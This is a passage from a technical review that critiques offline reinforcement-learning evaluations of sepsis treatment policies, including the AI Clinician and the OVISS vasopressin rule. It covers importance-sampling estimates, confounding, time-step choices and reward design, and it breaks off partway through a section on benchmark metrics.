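Converting the estimates into mortality rates makes them easier to judge. Hospital mortality in eRI was 16.4%, so the average reward without discounting would be 83.6 − 16.4 = 67.2. The clinicians' value of 56.9 implies an average discount factor of about 0.85. With the same factor, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 0.1% of patients die. If the patients who dominated the estimate had short records of nine steps, mortality would be about 4%. Even a rate of 4% would mean that different doses of fluid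 and vasopressor could prevent three quarters of deaths from sepsis, which is hard to believe.

The estimate also appears to have depended on very few patients. A survivor with a full 18-step record contributes $100\times0.99^{17}=84.3$, which equals the reported lower quartile. Komorowski and colleagues repeated the test with slow laboratory results moved four hours later, because clinicians would not have seen them immediately. The lower quartile and median were then both 85.1, so at least a quarter of the bootstrap estimates were practically identical. The upper quartile was 86.0. A single survivor contributes 85.1 with a 17-step record and 86.0 with a 16-step record.

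The simplest explanation is that one surviving patient often had nearly all the weight. This is an inference from rounded figures, and the article gives no effective sample size to check it against. If this inference is right, the narrow interquartile range reflects a lack of data, like the zero-width bootstrap interval for 25 survivors.

### Experiments on related data

Gottesman and colleagues posted their study in May 2018, five months before the AI Clinician appeared. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote the study and also worked on the AI Clinician. The study used sepsis patients from the same database and 750 clusters, but the researchers trained their own policy, so the results are evidence about the method and not direct measurements of the AI Clinician.

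They split the patients into training and test sets 50 times and compared several estimators. Without normalised weights, the estimates were often many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The fitted model gave values of 50 to 70, compared with about 30 for physicians. With their discount, the value would be only about 51 if every patient survived after an average stay, so a value of 50 implies almost no deaths. A value of 70 would require everyone to survive and leave after about seven steps.

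The weighted doubly robust estimator valued the learned policy more highly than the physicians' policy, with a fairly narrow spread. But that estimator starts from the fitted model and can retain some of the model's overestimation. The advantage disappeared under weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model. Neither result is strong evidence, because on average only 25 test patients had a non-zero weight.

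Because there were few matches, Gottesman and colleagues recommended evaluating policies that stay close to clinicians' practice and offer more than one acceptable action in each state, leaving the doctor to choose among them. Both changes would give more patients a useful weight.

### Why never treating looked best

The zero-drug policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors, had the highest estimated value under the weighted per-decision estimator. A patient's weight drops to zero once they receive either treatment. Patients who received neither during their whole stay were mostly not very ill, so their survival rate was high.

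Importance weights cannot correct for this if the log contains no severe patients who went untreated. Suppose half of 3,855 patients are mild cases, whom clinicians leave untreated 80% of the time at each step, and the other half are severe cases, whom they leave untreated 20% of the time. Without treatment, 95% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones would survive.

| Group | Chance of 13 untreated steps | Expected number in the log |
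|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5.5% | 106 |
| Severe | 0.00000008% | 0.000002 |

The zero-drug policy's true survival rate is 72.5%, but WIS estimates 95% because all the remaining patients are mild cases. Severity is fully recorded in this example, so confounding does not cause the error, though any unrecorded severity would bias the estimate further.

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues gave much the same explanation. They put the off-policy estimates for their own sepsis policy in a supplement and relied mainly on medical judgement and a physiological model to argue that the policy was reasonable.

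### The U-curve

As a second line of evidence for the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues plotted mortality against the average difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. This analysis did not use importance weights. Mortality was lowest where the difference was close to zero and generally rose on either side, forming a U-shaped curve. The plot seems to show that patients do best when clinicians follow the policy.

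Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve for their own learned policy. They then drew the curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both curves had the same U shape, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable.

For the never-treat policy, the difference between the recommended and actual dose is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the difference. The other policies show a similar pattern because doses are very skewed. Four of the five dose levels are small compared with the largest doses patients received, so most recommendations are close to zero on the scale of the plot.

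| Vasopressor received (µg/kg/min) | Patients | Mortality | Difference if the policy always recommends 0 | Difference if a coin toss picks 0 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 10% | 0 | 0 or −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 or 0 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 45% | 1.0 | 1.0 or 0.9 |

Neither policy uses any information about the patient, yet for both, mortality is 12% among patients whose treatment was within 0.1 of the recommendation and 45% among the rest.

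Judging by the published figures, this seems to have been a serious problem for the AI Clinician. Patients in eRI received a vasopressor dose very close to the recommended one 58% of the time. But clinicians gave no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, so the two must have matched on no vasopressor at least 53% of the time. These cases therefore made up nearly all of the agreement.

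Some later studies include a useless policy as a control. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, uses random treatment to check whether an association between policy and outcome is an artefact. *Position* (2024), a critique based on more than 17,000 evaluation experiments with sepsis data, found that random baselines sometimes beat learned policies, depending on the evaluation method and the reward.

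### The zero-drug objection and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues published the most detailed critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, in February 2019. They started from a chart in the original article, in which the zero-drug policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy in most of the 500 models. They thought it implausible that withholding treatment from everyone would be better than current care, and concluded that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

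They blamed importance sampling because it ignores patients whom the policy would have treated differently. In their view, this could leave difficult cases out of the AI policy's evaluation. They wrongly wrote that the method gives the most weight to matching actions that led to good outcomes; importance weights do not depend on outcomes. Their main point is sound when few patients match, because the sickest patients may then be missing from the estimate.

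Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied the following month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the zero-drug estimate is misleading, because WIS discards everyone who received a drug and leaves only the healthiest patients. They denied that this affected the AI policy, which gives more vasopressors than clinicians do. They argued that if the AI policy favoured healthy patients, it would mostly recommend no treatment. They added that the clinicians' policy is closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI policy is, but has the lowest value of the three.

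The reply explains the zero-drug result convincingly but does not rule out selection bias in the AI policy's estimate. During evaluation, the estimator selects patients whose treatment matched the policy, and those patients can be unusually healthy even if the policy often recommends vasopressors. The comparison with clinicians does not rule out this bias either, because the clinicians' value is an average over all patients and involves no selection. Komorowski and colleagues could have settled the question by reporting the severity, length of stay and weights of the patients who dominated the AI policy's estimate. Instead, they wrote that there was no indication of a bias towards the least sick.

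### Agreement at each step

To show that the policy did not recommend exotic treatments, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action. This is useful evidence about coverage because the log contains examples of most recommendations. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, at most 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action.

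WIS also needs agreement over whole trajectories, which agreement at single steps does not guarantee. Fluid doses in eRI were close to the recommendation 36% of the time. At that rate, the chance of matching at 13 independent steps would be about one in 590,000, so we would expect no complete matches among 79,073 patients. Complete matches are more common than this calculation suggests because real decisions are not independent. A patient who needs no treatment for hours can match many times in a row, so the extra matches come mainly from stable patients.

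### The simulated mortality

Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the model of patients' transitions fitted the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy, in batches of 2,500. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42.

This shows that the model reproduces two averages under current practice. As in the earlier example of actions A and B, that is weak evidence about a different policy. It also doesn't show that the model fits current practice well. Ji and colleagues point out in a footnote that the distributions of length differed even though the averages were similar. In their replication, the real distribution was bell-shaped, while the simulated one declined steadily, with far too many short stays.

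The reply's own numbers support the same conclusion. It reports a standard deviation of 0.23 steps for the simulated length and 3.75 for the real length, but 0.23 appears to be the spread of batch averages, because the spread reported for mortality, 0.86 percentage points, is about what batches of 2,500 patients would produce by chance. If so, the standard deviation for individual simulated patients is about $0.23 \times \sqrt{2500} = 11.5$ steps, about three times the real figure.

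### Untreated low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018 but received a link to it only days before they published, so they built their own version. It used one-hour time steps and data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Mortality in this group was 40%. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, compared with 15 to 20 for clinicians. Yet the policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mm Hg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35.

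Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a single hand-picked patient and a different model, trained on a small part of their data. They also noted that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little change in vasopressors, perhaps because of unrecorded circumstances. Their objection to the comparison is correct, and no firm conclusion about the AI Clinician can be drawn from the example. But the point about unrecorded circumstances also applies to their own study. They say they may have included such patients too, and if unrecorded circumstances explain how doctors treated those patients, the AI Clinician's data are confounded.

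A decision to stop aggressive treatment is a likely example. The original study excluded patients who died within 24 hours of the end of data collection if their doctors had started and then stopped vasopressors. This exclusion would miss patients who died later, and patients who never received vasopressors because their doctors had already decided to stop aggressive treatment.

The two groups also disagreed about which patients to study. Jeter and colleagues argued that about two thirds of the patients never received vasopressors and so did not need the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues replied that deciding when to start a drug is among the hardest parts of medicine, so the study had to include patients who had not received it. The reply is persuasive about what a useful policy should do, but including these patients also makes it easier for a policy to agree with clinicians, so separate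 results for patients in shock would have been more informative. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour time steps are coarse.

### The second database

Jeter and colleagues also doubted the external test. They calculated that 83.5% of patients in eRI would have had sepsis, which they considered absurd. The reply showed that their calculation left out more than 900,000 patients who had received no antibiotics or had no samples taken for culture. Including them lowers the rate to about 10.4%, which settles that objection.

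The critics also questioned the quality of the records, since the study had dropped 331 of the database's 459 intensive-care units. Komorowski and colleagues answered that many units did not record infusions reliably, and that they had set the exclusion criteria in advance. This defence is reasonable, but the exclusions mean that the result applies mainly to units that keep good records.

A further objection concerned the U-curves. In MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than the policy recommended, but in eRI, a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres made no difference. The reply attributed this to the small MIMIC-III test set and to medical uncertainty about restricting fluids. It also acknowledged a flaw in the original plots, which averaged differences over time, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect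 match.

Komorowski and colleagues therefore published new plots based on the total absolute difference. This stops errors from cancelling but does not remove the link between dose and severity. The total also increases with the length of the record, which adds another difference between patients.

Testing on a second database is a good way to catch a policy that merely fits one hospital's records. It is much less useful against confounding, because doctors in other hospitals also give more treatment to patients who look worse. The same bias can therefore appear in the new data and look like a successful replication.

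### Trajectory inspection

Once the code was public, Ji and colleagues used it to replicate the AI Clinician on 20,090 admissions. Their method, trajectory inspection, lets clinicians examine the fitted model's predictions for individual patients. It selects cases where the policy recommends much more aggressive treatment than usual, or where the model predicts a much better outcome than the patient had. It then simulates several possible futures for each patient, and clinicians compare these with the medical record.

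The first patient was recovering well from heart surgery. The most common choice for patients in the same state was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor. Clinicians had made the common choice 161 times, and 148 of those patients had survived. They had made the recommended choice only six times, and all six patients had survived. If the two treatments were equally good, all six would survive about 60% of the time, so the record gives almost no reason to prefer the aggressive one. The policy could still recommend it because the rule excluded only actions with fewer than five examples.

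Similar recommendations were common. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, clinicians had taken it 6.4 times on average, compared with 154.5 times for the most common action. These states made up 26.2% of all transitions in the training data. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of them, but the policy recommended one in 87 and a large dose in 49. The reply's figure of 513 states is compatible with this because it describes the states where the recommended action was more common.

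The second patient had advanced lung cancer and died after a decision to stop aggressive treatment. All five simulations predicted survival, and two ended within four hours. The recommended doses could not have treated the cancer, so the prediction was not credible.

Ji and colleagues traced the early endings to a problem in how the data were prepared. The study cut long stays off at 20 steps and recorded them as ending there, in either survival or death. The model does not track how long a patient has been in hospital, so it learned that even a critically ill patient might leave at any moment. Doctors normally take patients off vasopressors before discharge, but 52.8% of the simulated patients who survived were still receiving them at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training data.

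These faults undermine the policy, which came from optimising the model. They don't directly affect the WIS estimate, because WIS uses only the clinicians' and the policy's action probabilities, not the model's predictions. The two patients can't show how often the policy would be wrong, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose extreme cases. The counts across all states are better evidence of a general problem.

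Other sepsis policies have erred in the opposite direction. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because the patients who receive it are more likely to die. A policy can thus be too cautious in some states because of confounding and too aggressive in others because a few patients survived by chance, and a single average value would not reveal either error.

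### Guidelines and later checks

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, January 2019), which appeared a month before the critique. It advises readers of such studies to ask whether the algorithm had access to every variable that influenced doctors' decisions, how many patients the evaluation really used, and whether the policy would behave as intended in practice. It concludes that reinforcement learning is most reliable for refining existing practice.

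The article's main claim, that the AI Clinician's treatments were reliably better than clinicians', lacks adequate support. The patient records lacked some of what doctors knew, the article did not report how many patients the estimate effectively depended on, and later inspection found that some of the policy's recommendations made little clinical sense. These problems do not prove that the policy is worse than clinicians. In their reply, its developers described the work as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for clinical use, a much weaker claim than the article's.

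Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) have since tested the usual sepsis set-up more formally in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, using a check that is standard in medical statistics but rare in reinforcement learning. If the estimated treatment probabilities are right, reweighting should make the groups of patients who received different treatments similar. In the invented vasopressor log, 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated ones are severe, but after weighting, both figures are 50%. A remaining difference would suggest that the model of clinicians' choices is wrong.

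The check can only compare recorded variables, so passing it would not rule out a hidden cause. It also relies on products of importance weights, which become unstable over many steps. When Spear and colleagues used all 25 actions, the variances of the groups they compared were already diverging by the fourth of up to 18 steps. They conclude that either existing sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the available checks cannot assess such long sequences, and that in either case the studies cannot be called statistically robust.

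## How time steps, alignment and rewards change the results for sepsis policies

Every off-policy estimate starts from a table of states, actions and rewards, which an analyst builds from irregular hospital records. The analyst decides how to summarise a patient, how long each time step lasts, which measurements go with which dose, and what counts as a good outcome. These choices can change both the policy that an algorithm learns and its estimated value. An estimator cannot correct them because it works only from the finished table.

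### Defining the state

Gottesman and colleagues clustered the same patients repeatedly and compared the treatment advice that resulted. The advice agreed only 26% of the time with 100 clusters and 14% of the time with 200. Two policies that picked among the 25 treatments at random would agree about 4% of the time. An analyst would have had no strong reason to prefer one clustering over another, yet the choice would have changed the advice for most patients.

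The choice of available actions also affects the results. In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues let the algorithm decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options.

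Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested such choices more systematically in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, using the records of 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Their baseline policy used one-hour steps and a neural network that summarised each patient's history, including earlier treatments. They then changed one or two parts of the analysis at a time and recorded how often the resulting policy recommended each dose.

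| Version of the analysis | No vasopressor | Highest vasopressor level |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' actual decisions | 84% | 4% |
| Baseline policy | 40% | 16% |
| Different type of summary network | 23% | 17% |
| Baseline without earlier treatments in the state | 0% | 13% |
| Different network, without earlier treatments | 1% | 60% |
| Baseline from different random starts | 27% to 48% | 8% to 23% |

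Leaving earlier treatments out of the state had the largest effect, and Lu and colleagues explain this convincingly. Clinicians hold back further fluid from patients who have already had a lot, and those patients also tend to do worse. If the state omits earlier doses, patients who receive more fluid now seem to do better because of it, when part of the reason is that they had received less before. Three earlier sepsis studies had left out treatment history.

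The variation between random starts is harder to dismiss, because the data and medical assumptions stayed the same. Lu and colleagues found that policies trained from different random starts recommended quite different treatment but had similar estimated values under the weighted doubly robust estimator. All of the policies gave vasopressors far more often than physicians did, so it seems more likely that the estimator failed to separate good policies from bad ones than that the choice of dose makes little difference to patients.

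### Pairing a dose with later measurements

Suppose a patient arrives with a blood pressure of 55 mm Hg. A nurse starts a vasopressor after one hour, and the pressure rises to 75 and stays there. With four-hour steps, the record becomes:

| Hours | Average blood pressure | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 70 mm Hg | Started |
| 4 to 8 | 75 mm Hg | Continued |

If the analyst reads each row as a state and the action taken in it, the first row appears to show a clinician starting the drug at a pressure of 70. The clinician actually responded to a pressure of 55. The row's average is higher because most of its measurements came after the drug had started to work. Frost and colleagues call this look-ahead bias.

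The error can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. Suppose 100 patients all have low blood pressure when clinicians decide whether to treat them, and the clinicians treat half of them at random.

| Group | Pressure recorded for the step | Patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, drug worked | Normal | 30 | 27 |
| Treated, drug failed | Low | 20 | 10 |
| Untreated | Low | 50 | 30 |

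The drug raises survival from 60% to 74%. But in the misaligned table, the only treated patients with low pressure are those for whom the drug failed. Their survival rate is 50%, compared with 60% for untreated patients with low pressure. An algorithm would therefore learn to withhold the drug from patients with low pressure and give it to those with normal pressure.

Testing this policy on new patients' records does not reveal the mistake if the analyst prepares them in the same way. Importance sampling gives each untreated patient a weight of 1.4 and each patient whose drug worked a weight of 1. The estimated survival rate is 69%, slightly better than the 67% clinicians achieved. The usual diagnostics also look normal, with an average weight of exactly 1 and an effective sample size of 78 out of 100. On a real ward, however, every patient has low blood pressure when the decision is made,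 so the policy would treat nobody and 60% would survive.

Sun and Tang avoid the problem by pairing the measurements up to the end of one step with the dose given in the next. Lu and colleagues instead end a step early if a clinician gave a treatment partway through the hour, and move any later measurements into the following step. They describe this as rare in reinforcement learning but necessary.

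### What fixed time steps hide

Pairing each dose with the previous step's measurements also has a drawback, because it misses the reading that prompted the dose when both fall in the same step. Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, looking for cases where a nurse or doctor recorded abnormal blood sugar and then adjusted the insulin. After high readings, the median delay was 14 minutes. A reading and a response 14 minutes apart fall within the same one-hour step about 77% of the time, and the same four-hour step about 94% of the time.

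When a high blood sugar reading and the insulin dose it prompted fall in the same time step, the analyst pairs the dose with blood sugar from the step before, so the high reading appears to come after the dose. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of cases even with one-hour steps, and more often with longer ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

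Frost and colleagues used their diabetes simulator to test whether these distortions matter. They trained a competent but imperfect policy to act as the clinician, with random gaps of 10 minutes to two hours between its decisions. They recorded ten million time steps of its treatment and trained new policies on four versions of the data. One version kept the original decision times, another treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision, and the other two grouped the records into two-hour and four-hour steps. They then ran the new policies on virtual patients they had not used to train either the simulated clinician or the new policies.

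The original decision times gave the best results for both algorithms meant to improve on the simulated clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than that clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) did not detect this because it learned from the same distorted records as the policies. On the 10-minute version, FQE was fairly accurate, but the policies still performed poorly. An accurate evaluation of a poor policy is more useful to a hospital than a good policy with an inaccurate evaluation.

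These results concern insulin, and the size of the effect may differ for sepsis. The simulated clinician also returned at random times, whereas real clinicians return sooner when a patient gets worse. Still, Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had used the practice they tested, resampling data into fixed time steps.

### Comparing one, two, four and eight hours

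Shorter steps follow treatment more closely, but changing the step length can also change a learned policy in unexpected ways. When Lu and colleagues changed from one-hour to four-hour steps, their policy went from recommending fluid in 32% of decisions to 68%. The physicians' share rose only from 40% to 49%, an expected increase because a longer step is more likely to include a dose.

Sun and Tang ran the most careful comparison of step sizes for sepsis, using 18,377 intensive-care stays. They used the same patients at every step size and scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step. They also tested policies learned at one step size on data prepared at another. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, for example, they assumed it would repeat its recommendation in each of the four steps. The table gives their weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimates of survival out of 100.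 The figure for clinicians was 94.1.

| Step used for learning | 1-hour test data | 2-hour test data | 4-hour test data | 8-hour test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Effective sample size | 26 to 50 | 45 to 81 | 144 to 163 | 306 to 341 |

The four-hour policies score well above clinicians on one-hour data and well below them on two-hour data. This is partly because Sun and Tang selected a separate policy for each combination, so the scores in a row come from different policies. Changing the model of clinicians' behaviour used during learning also lowered the score for four-hour learning on one-hour data from 97.6 to 90.6.

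Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned with one-hour or two-hour steps performed best overall. The evidence is weak, because the 95% intervals for 15 of the 16 estimates in the table include the clinicians' 94.1. The lower end of the remaining interval is 94.12, and one such exception among 16 could easily occur by chance. Their FQE intervals are much narrower, but they are not a reliable measure of uncertainty, because ten of the 16 FQE estimates lie outside their own intervals.

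In the bottom row, going from eight-hour to one-hour steps cuts the effective sample size from over 300 to 50 or less, because the policy has more opportunities to disagree with clinicians. A hospital therefore has to choose between describing treatment realistically and basing the estimate on a reasonable number of patients. Keeping the original decision times, as Frost and colleagues recommend, makes the description more realistic but does not fix the small sample size.

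Sun and Tang used a discount factor of 0.99 per step during learning, so shorter steps also unintentionally made the discount per hour steeper. Survival at the end of an 80-hour record is worth about 45 points at the first decision with one-hour steps, but about 83 with four-hour steps. Some of the differences between the policies may therefore come from the different weights on later outcomes.

### Choosing the reward

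Studies also define survival differently. Sun and Tang count a patient as a survivor if they were alive at discharge or at the end of the record, which lasts at most 80 hours. Gottesman and colleagues, who used the same database, count patients who were alive after 90 days. Mortality was 5.9% in Sun and Tang's data and 21% in Gottesman and colleagues' sample, though the studies also selected patients differently, so the definition does not explain the whole gap. But under Sun and Tang's definition, a treatment that only delayed death beyond the end of the record would count as a success.

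A reward that covers a longer period can introduce other problems. Lu and colleagues' baseline reward was the hourly change in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. They compared it with a reward based on survival over a year, or on the severity of organ failure for those who survived the year:

$$U=\begin{cases}\log\left(1+\dfrac{M-Y}{C}\right)&\text{if the patient survived the year}\\[2ex]\log\left(1+\dfrac{H}{8760}\right)&\text{if the patient died after }H\text{ hours.}\end{cases}$$

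Here $Y$ is the patient's final organ-failure score, $M$ is the worst possible score, and $C$ sets how much that score matters. With $C=100$, the policy gave the highest dose of fluid 40% of the time. The formula may be partly responsible because, unless it was misprinted, it can reward a late death more than survival. If $M=24$, the policy earns $\log 1.2=0.18$ for a patient who survives the year with a score of 4, but $\log 1.5=0.41$ for one who dies after six months.

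Policies trained with the long-term rewards also varied more between random starts. Lu and colleagues could not apply the weighted doubly robust estimator to these policies, so they chose among them using the learning algorithm's own estimates of their value.

### The OVISS vasopressin rule

Such choices affect a result that looks strong in the most prominent recent sepsis study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). The study examined when clinicians should add vasopressin as a second vasopressor in septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. It used records of 14,453 patients with septic shock who were all receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor.

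The researchers used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule that recommended each hour whether to start vasopressin or wait. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from three external datasets. Among the external patients, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87%, while clinicians gave it to 31%. The rule also tended to recommend starting the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 for clinicians.

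On the validation data, the WIS estimate of the reward was 31 points higher for the rule than for clinicians' decisions (95% interval 15 to 52). On only the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). This interval is too wide to confirm or contradict the overall result.

The estimate may depend on a small share of the patients. Only 338 external patients started vasopressin in the same hour the rule advised it. The rule never advised it for another 1,333, and clinicians gave it to some of them anyway. So at most about 16% of the external patients received exactly the treatment the rule recommended throughout. The main article does not report an effective sample size.

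#### What the 31 points measure

The reward combined death with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ-failure score and norepinephrine dose. A death subtracted 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine added 1, according to *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example.

It is unclear how many lives the 31 points represent. About 41% of the external patients died, so preventing every death would add only about 8 points on this scale. But Kalimouttou and colleagues report a difference of 29 points for the mortality part of the reward alone, so they must have used a different scale for the published results.

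Murray and colleagues' main concern is that small rewards can add up over many hours until they outweigh a death. Discounting makes this easier because it shrinks the penalty for a late death. With a discount of 0.99 per hour, a death at hour 120 subtracts only about 6 points when viewed from the first hour, so seven early reductions in norepinephrine would outweigh it. This matters particularly for vasopressin, which is known to reduce the amount of norepinephrine patients need. An algorithm could earn points by starting vasopressin in nearly everyone, whether or not more of them survived. This may help explain why the rule recommended the drug so often.

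The researchers also tested a reward in which every component had the same weight. Murray and colleagues point out that this made mortality even less important. They recommend the opposite test, in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

#### The link with mortality

In a second analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues studied deaths directly. They recorded whether the clinicians' decision matched the rule in each hour and used a weighted regression to adjust for recorded differences between patients. Agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81). This is a better test than the U-curves for the AI Clinician because it adjusts for severity, but several reasonable changes to the analysis weakened the result.

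| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, external patients | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal reward weights | Not significant |
| Largest external dataset, adding hospital and unit variables | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |

The rule may still have a benefit even when a result isn't significant. For example, the interval for a discount of 0.95 still includes 0.81. The first three changes also alter the rule itself, so they test the method more than they test one fixed rule. But a hospital would have had no obvious reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour ones before seeing the results, and the case for the rule depends on that choice.

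With hourly steps, small changes in the discount greatly change how much later rewards count. A reward one day later keeps 79% of its value at a discount of 0.99, 29% at 0.95 and 8% at 0.90. Murray and colleagues argue that all three values strongly favour long-term outcomes, and suggest testing values between 0.5 and 0.7. Their argument seems mistaken for hourly decisions, since a death two days later counts for almost nothing even at 0.90. Changing the discount affected the link with mortality but hardly changed the WIS results.

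#### The E-value and the falsification tests

The researchers report an E-value of 1.46 for the main odds ratio. The E-value formula requires a risk ratio, and an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk when deaths are common. The usual approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio, which gives $\sqrt{0.81}=0.90$. Inverting this gives $RR=1.11$, and therefore

$$\text{E-value}=1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}\approx1.46.$$

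For the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, $\sqrt{0.91}=0.954$ and $RR=1.048$, so

$$\text{E-value}=1.048+\sqrt{1.048\times0.048}\approx1.27.$$

An unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both agreement and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. A ratio of 1.27 for each would be enough to make the interval include no effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that such a factor would have to increase both agreement with the rule and mortality, but this is the wrong direction, because that factor would hide a benefit. To create a false benefit, it would have to make agreement more likely and death less likely, or agreement less likely and death more likely.

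Good general care could explain the link between early vasopressin and survival. The records did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and Murray and colleagues add that the timing of antibiotics was also missing. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring, which they list among the ways the rule might improve outcomes. But if the closer monitoring saves patients, following the rule without it would not help.

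The study also included two falsification tests, which check for an effect where there should be none. In the first, agreement with the rule was not significantly associated with whether deaths occurred in odd or even hours (odds ratio 1.17, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.44). In the second, starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began was not associated with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30).

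Both intervals exclude a false benefit as large as the one in the main result, which counts in the study's favour. However, the first test is unlikely to reveal confounding, because severity and quality of care affect whether a patient dies but have little to do with whether the hour is odd or even. It can still reveal some other faults in the analysis. The second test is more relevant because it suggests that very early treatment does not look beneficial by itself, but it would be a poor test if such treatment really did affect survival.

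Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared the learned rule with three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. All three were associated with higher mortality than clinicians' decisions. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start vasopressin too late to be useful comparisons, and suggest a threshold of 0.25 instead. Since the learned rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, a simple threshold might do about as well.

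The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They say that the data did not fully capture clinicians' judgement, that confounding may have obscured the true effects, and that the rule needs randomised trials before bedside use. Their conclusion that the rule was "associated with reduced mortality" is accurate for the main analysis but leaves out how much that association depended on the set-up.

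### Using the rule in other hospitals

The external validation is a strength of the study because the link with mortality was consistent across three datasets from 227 hospitals. The rule therefore did not merely fit practice at the hospitals where the researchers developed it. Practice varied widely among the datasets, with clinicians giving vasopressin to 47% of patients in MIMIC-IV, 20% in eICU and 24% in the Pittsburgh data, while the rule advised it for 87% to 89% in all three.

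A rule can work in a new hospital only if its inputs mean the same thing there. Some differences between the datasets are too large to reflect medical practice alone. At the onset of shock, 57% of the Pittsburgh patients were on a ventilator, compared with 1% in MIMIC-IV. Murray and colleagues also doubt that analysts can reliably identify septic shock in MIMIC-IV and eICU using the study's criteria.

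MIMIC-IV and eICU contain only data from intensive care, while the Pittsburgh records also cover care elsewhere in the hospital. If a patient went into shock in the emergency department and reached intensive care five hours later, the time since the onset of shock would be five hours in the Pittsburgh data but zero in MIMIC-IV. That time was one of the four most important inputs to the rule, so the rule could give different recommendations for the same patient depending on which dataset was used.

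## How offline estimates compare with known results

The most direct way to check an offline estimate is to run the policy and see what happens. Researchers can do this in simulators, and sometimes on robots and websites, but rarely on patients. A log alone can't provide this check because, as *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) points out, it lacks the outcomes of actions that nobody took. Randomised trials of sepsis treatment provide some indirect evidence because they test the kinds of treatment that learned policies recommend.

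### Error, ranking and regret

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare estimates with true values in three ways. Absolute error is the distance between a policy's estimated and true value. Rank correlation measures how well the estimates put a set of policies in the right order, from 1 for a perfect order to −1 for a reversed one. Regret measures what an analyst loses by trusting the estimates to choose a policy:

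$$\text{regret@}k=\max_i V(\pi_i)-\max_{i\in\text{top }k}V(\pi_i),$$

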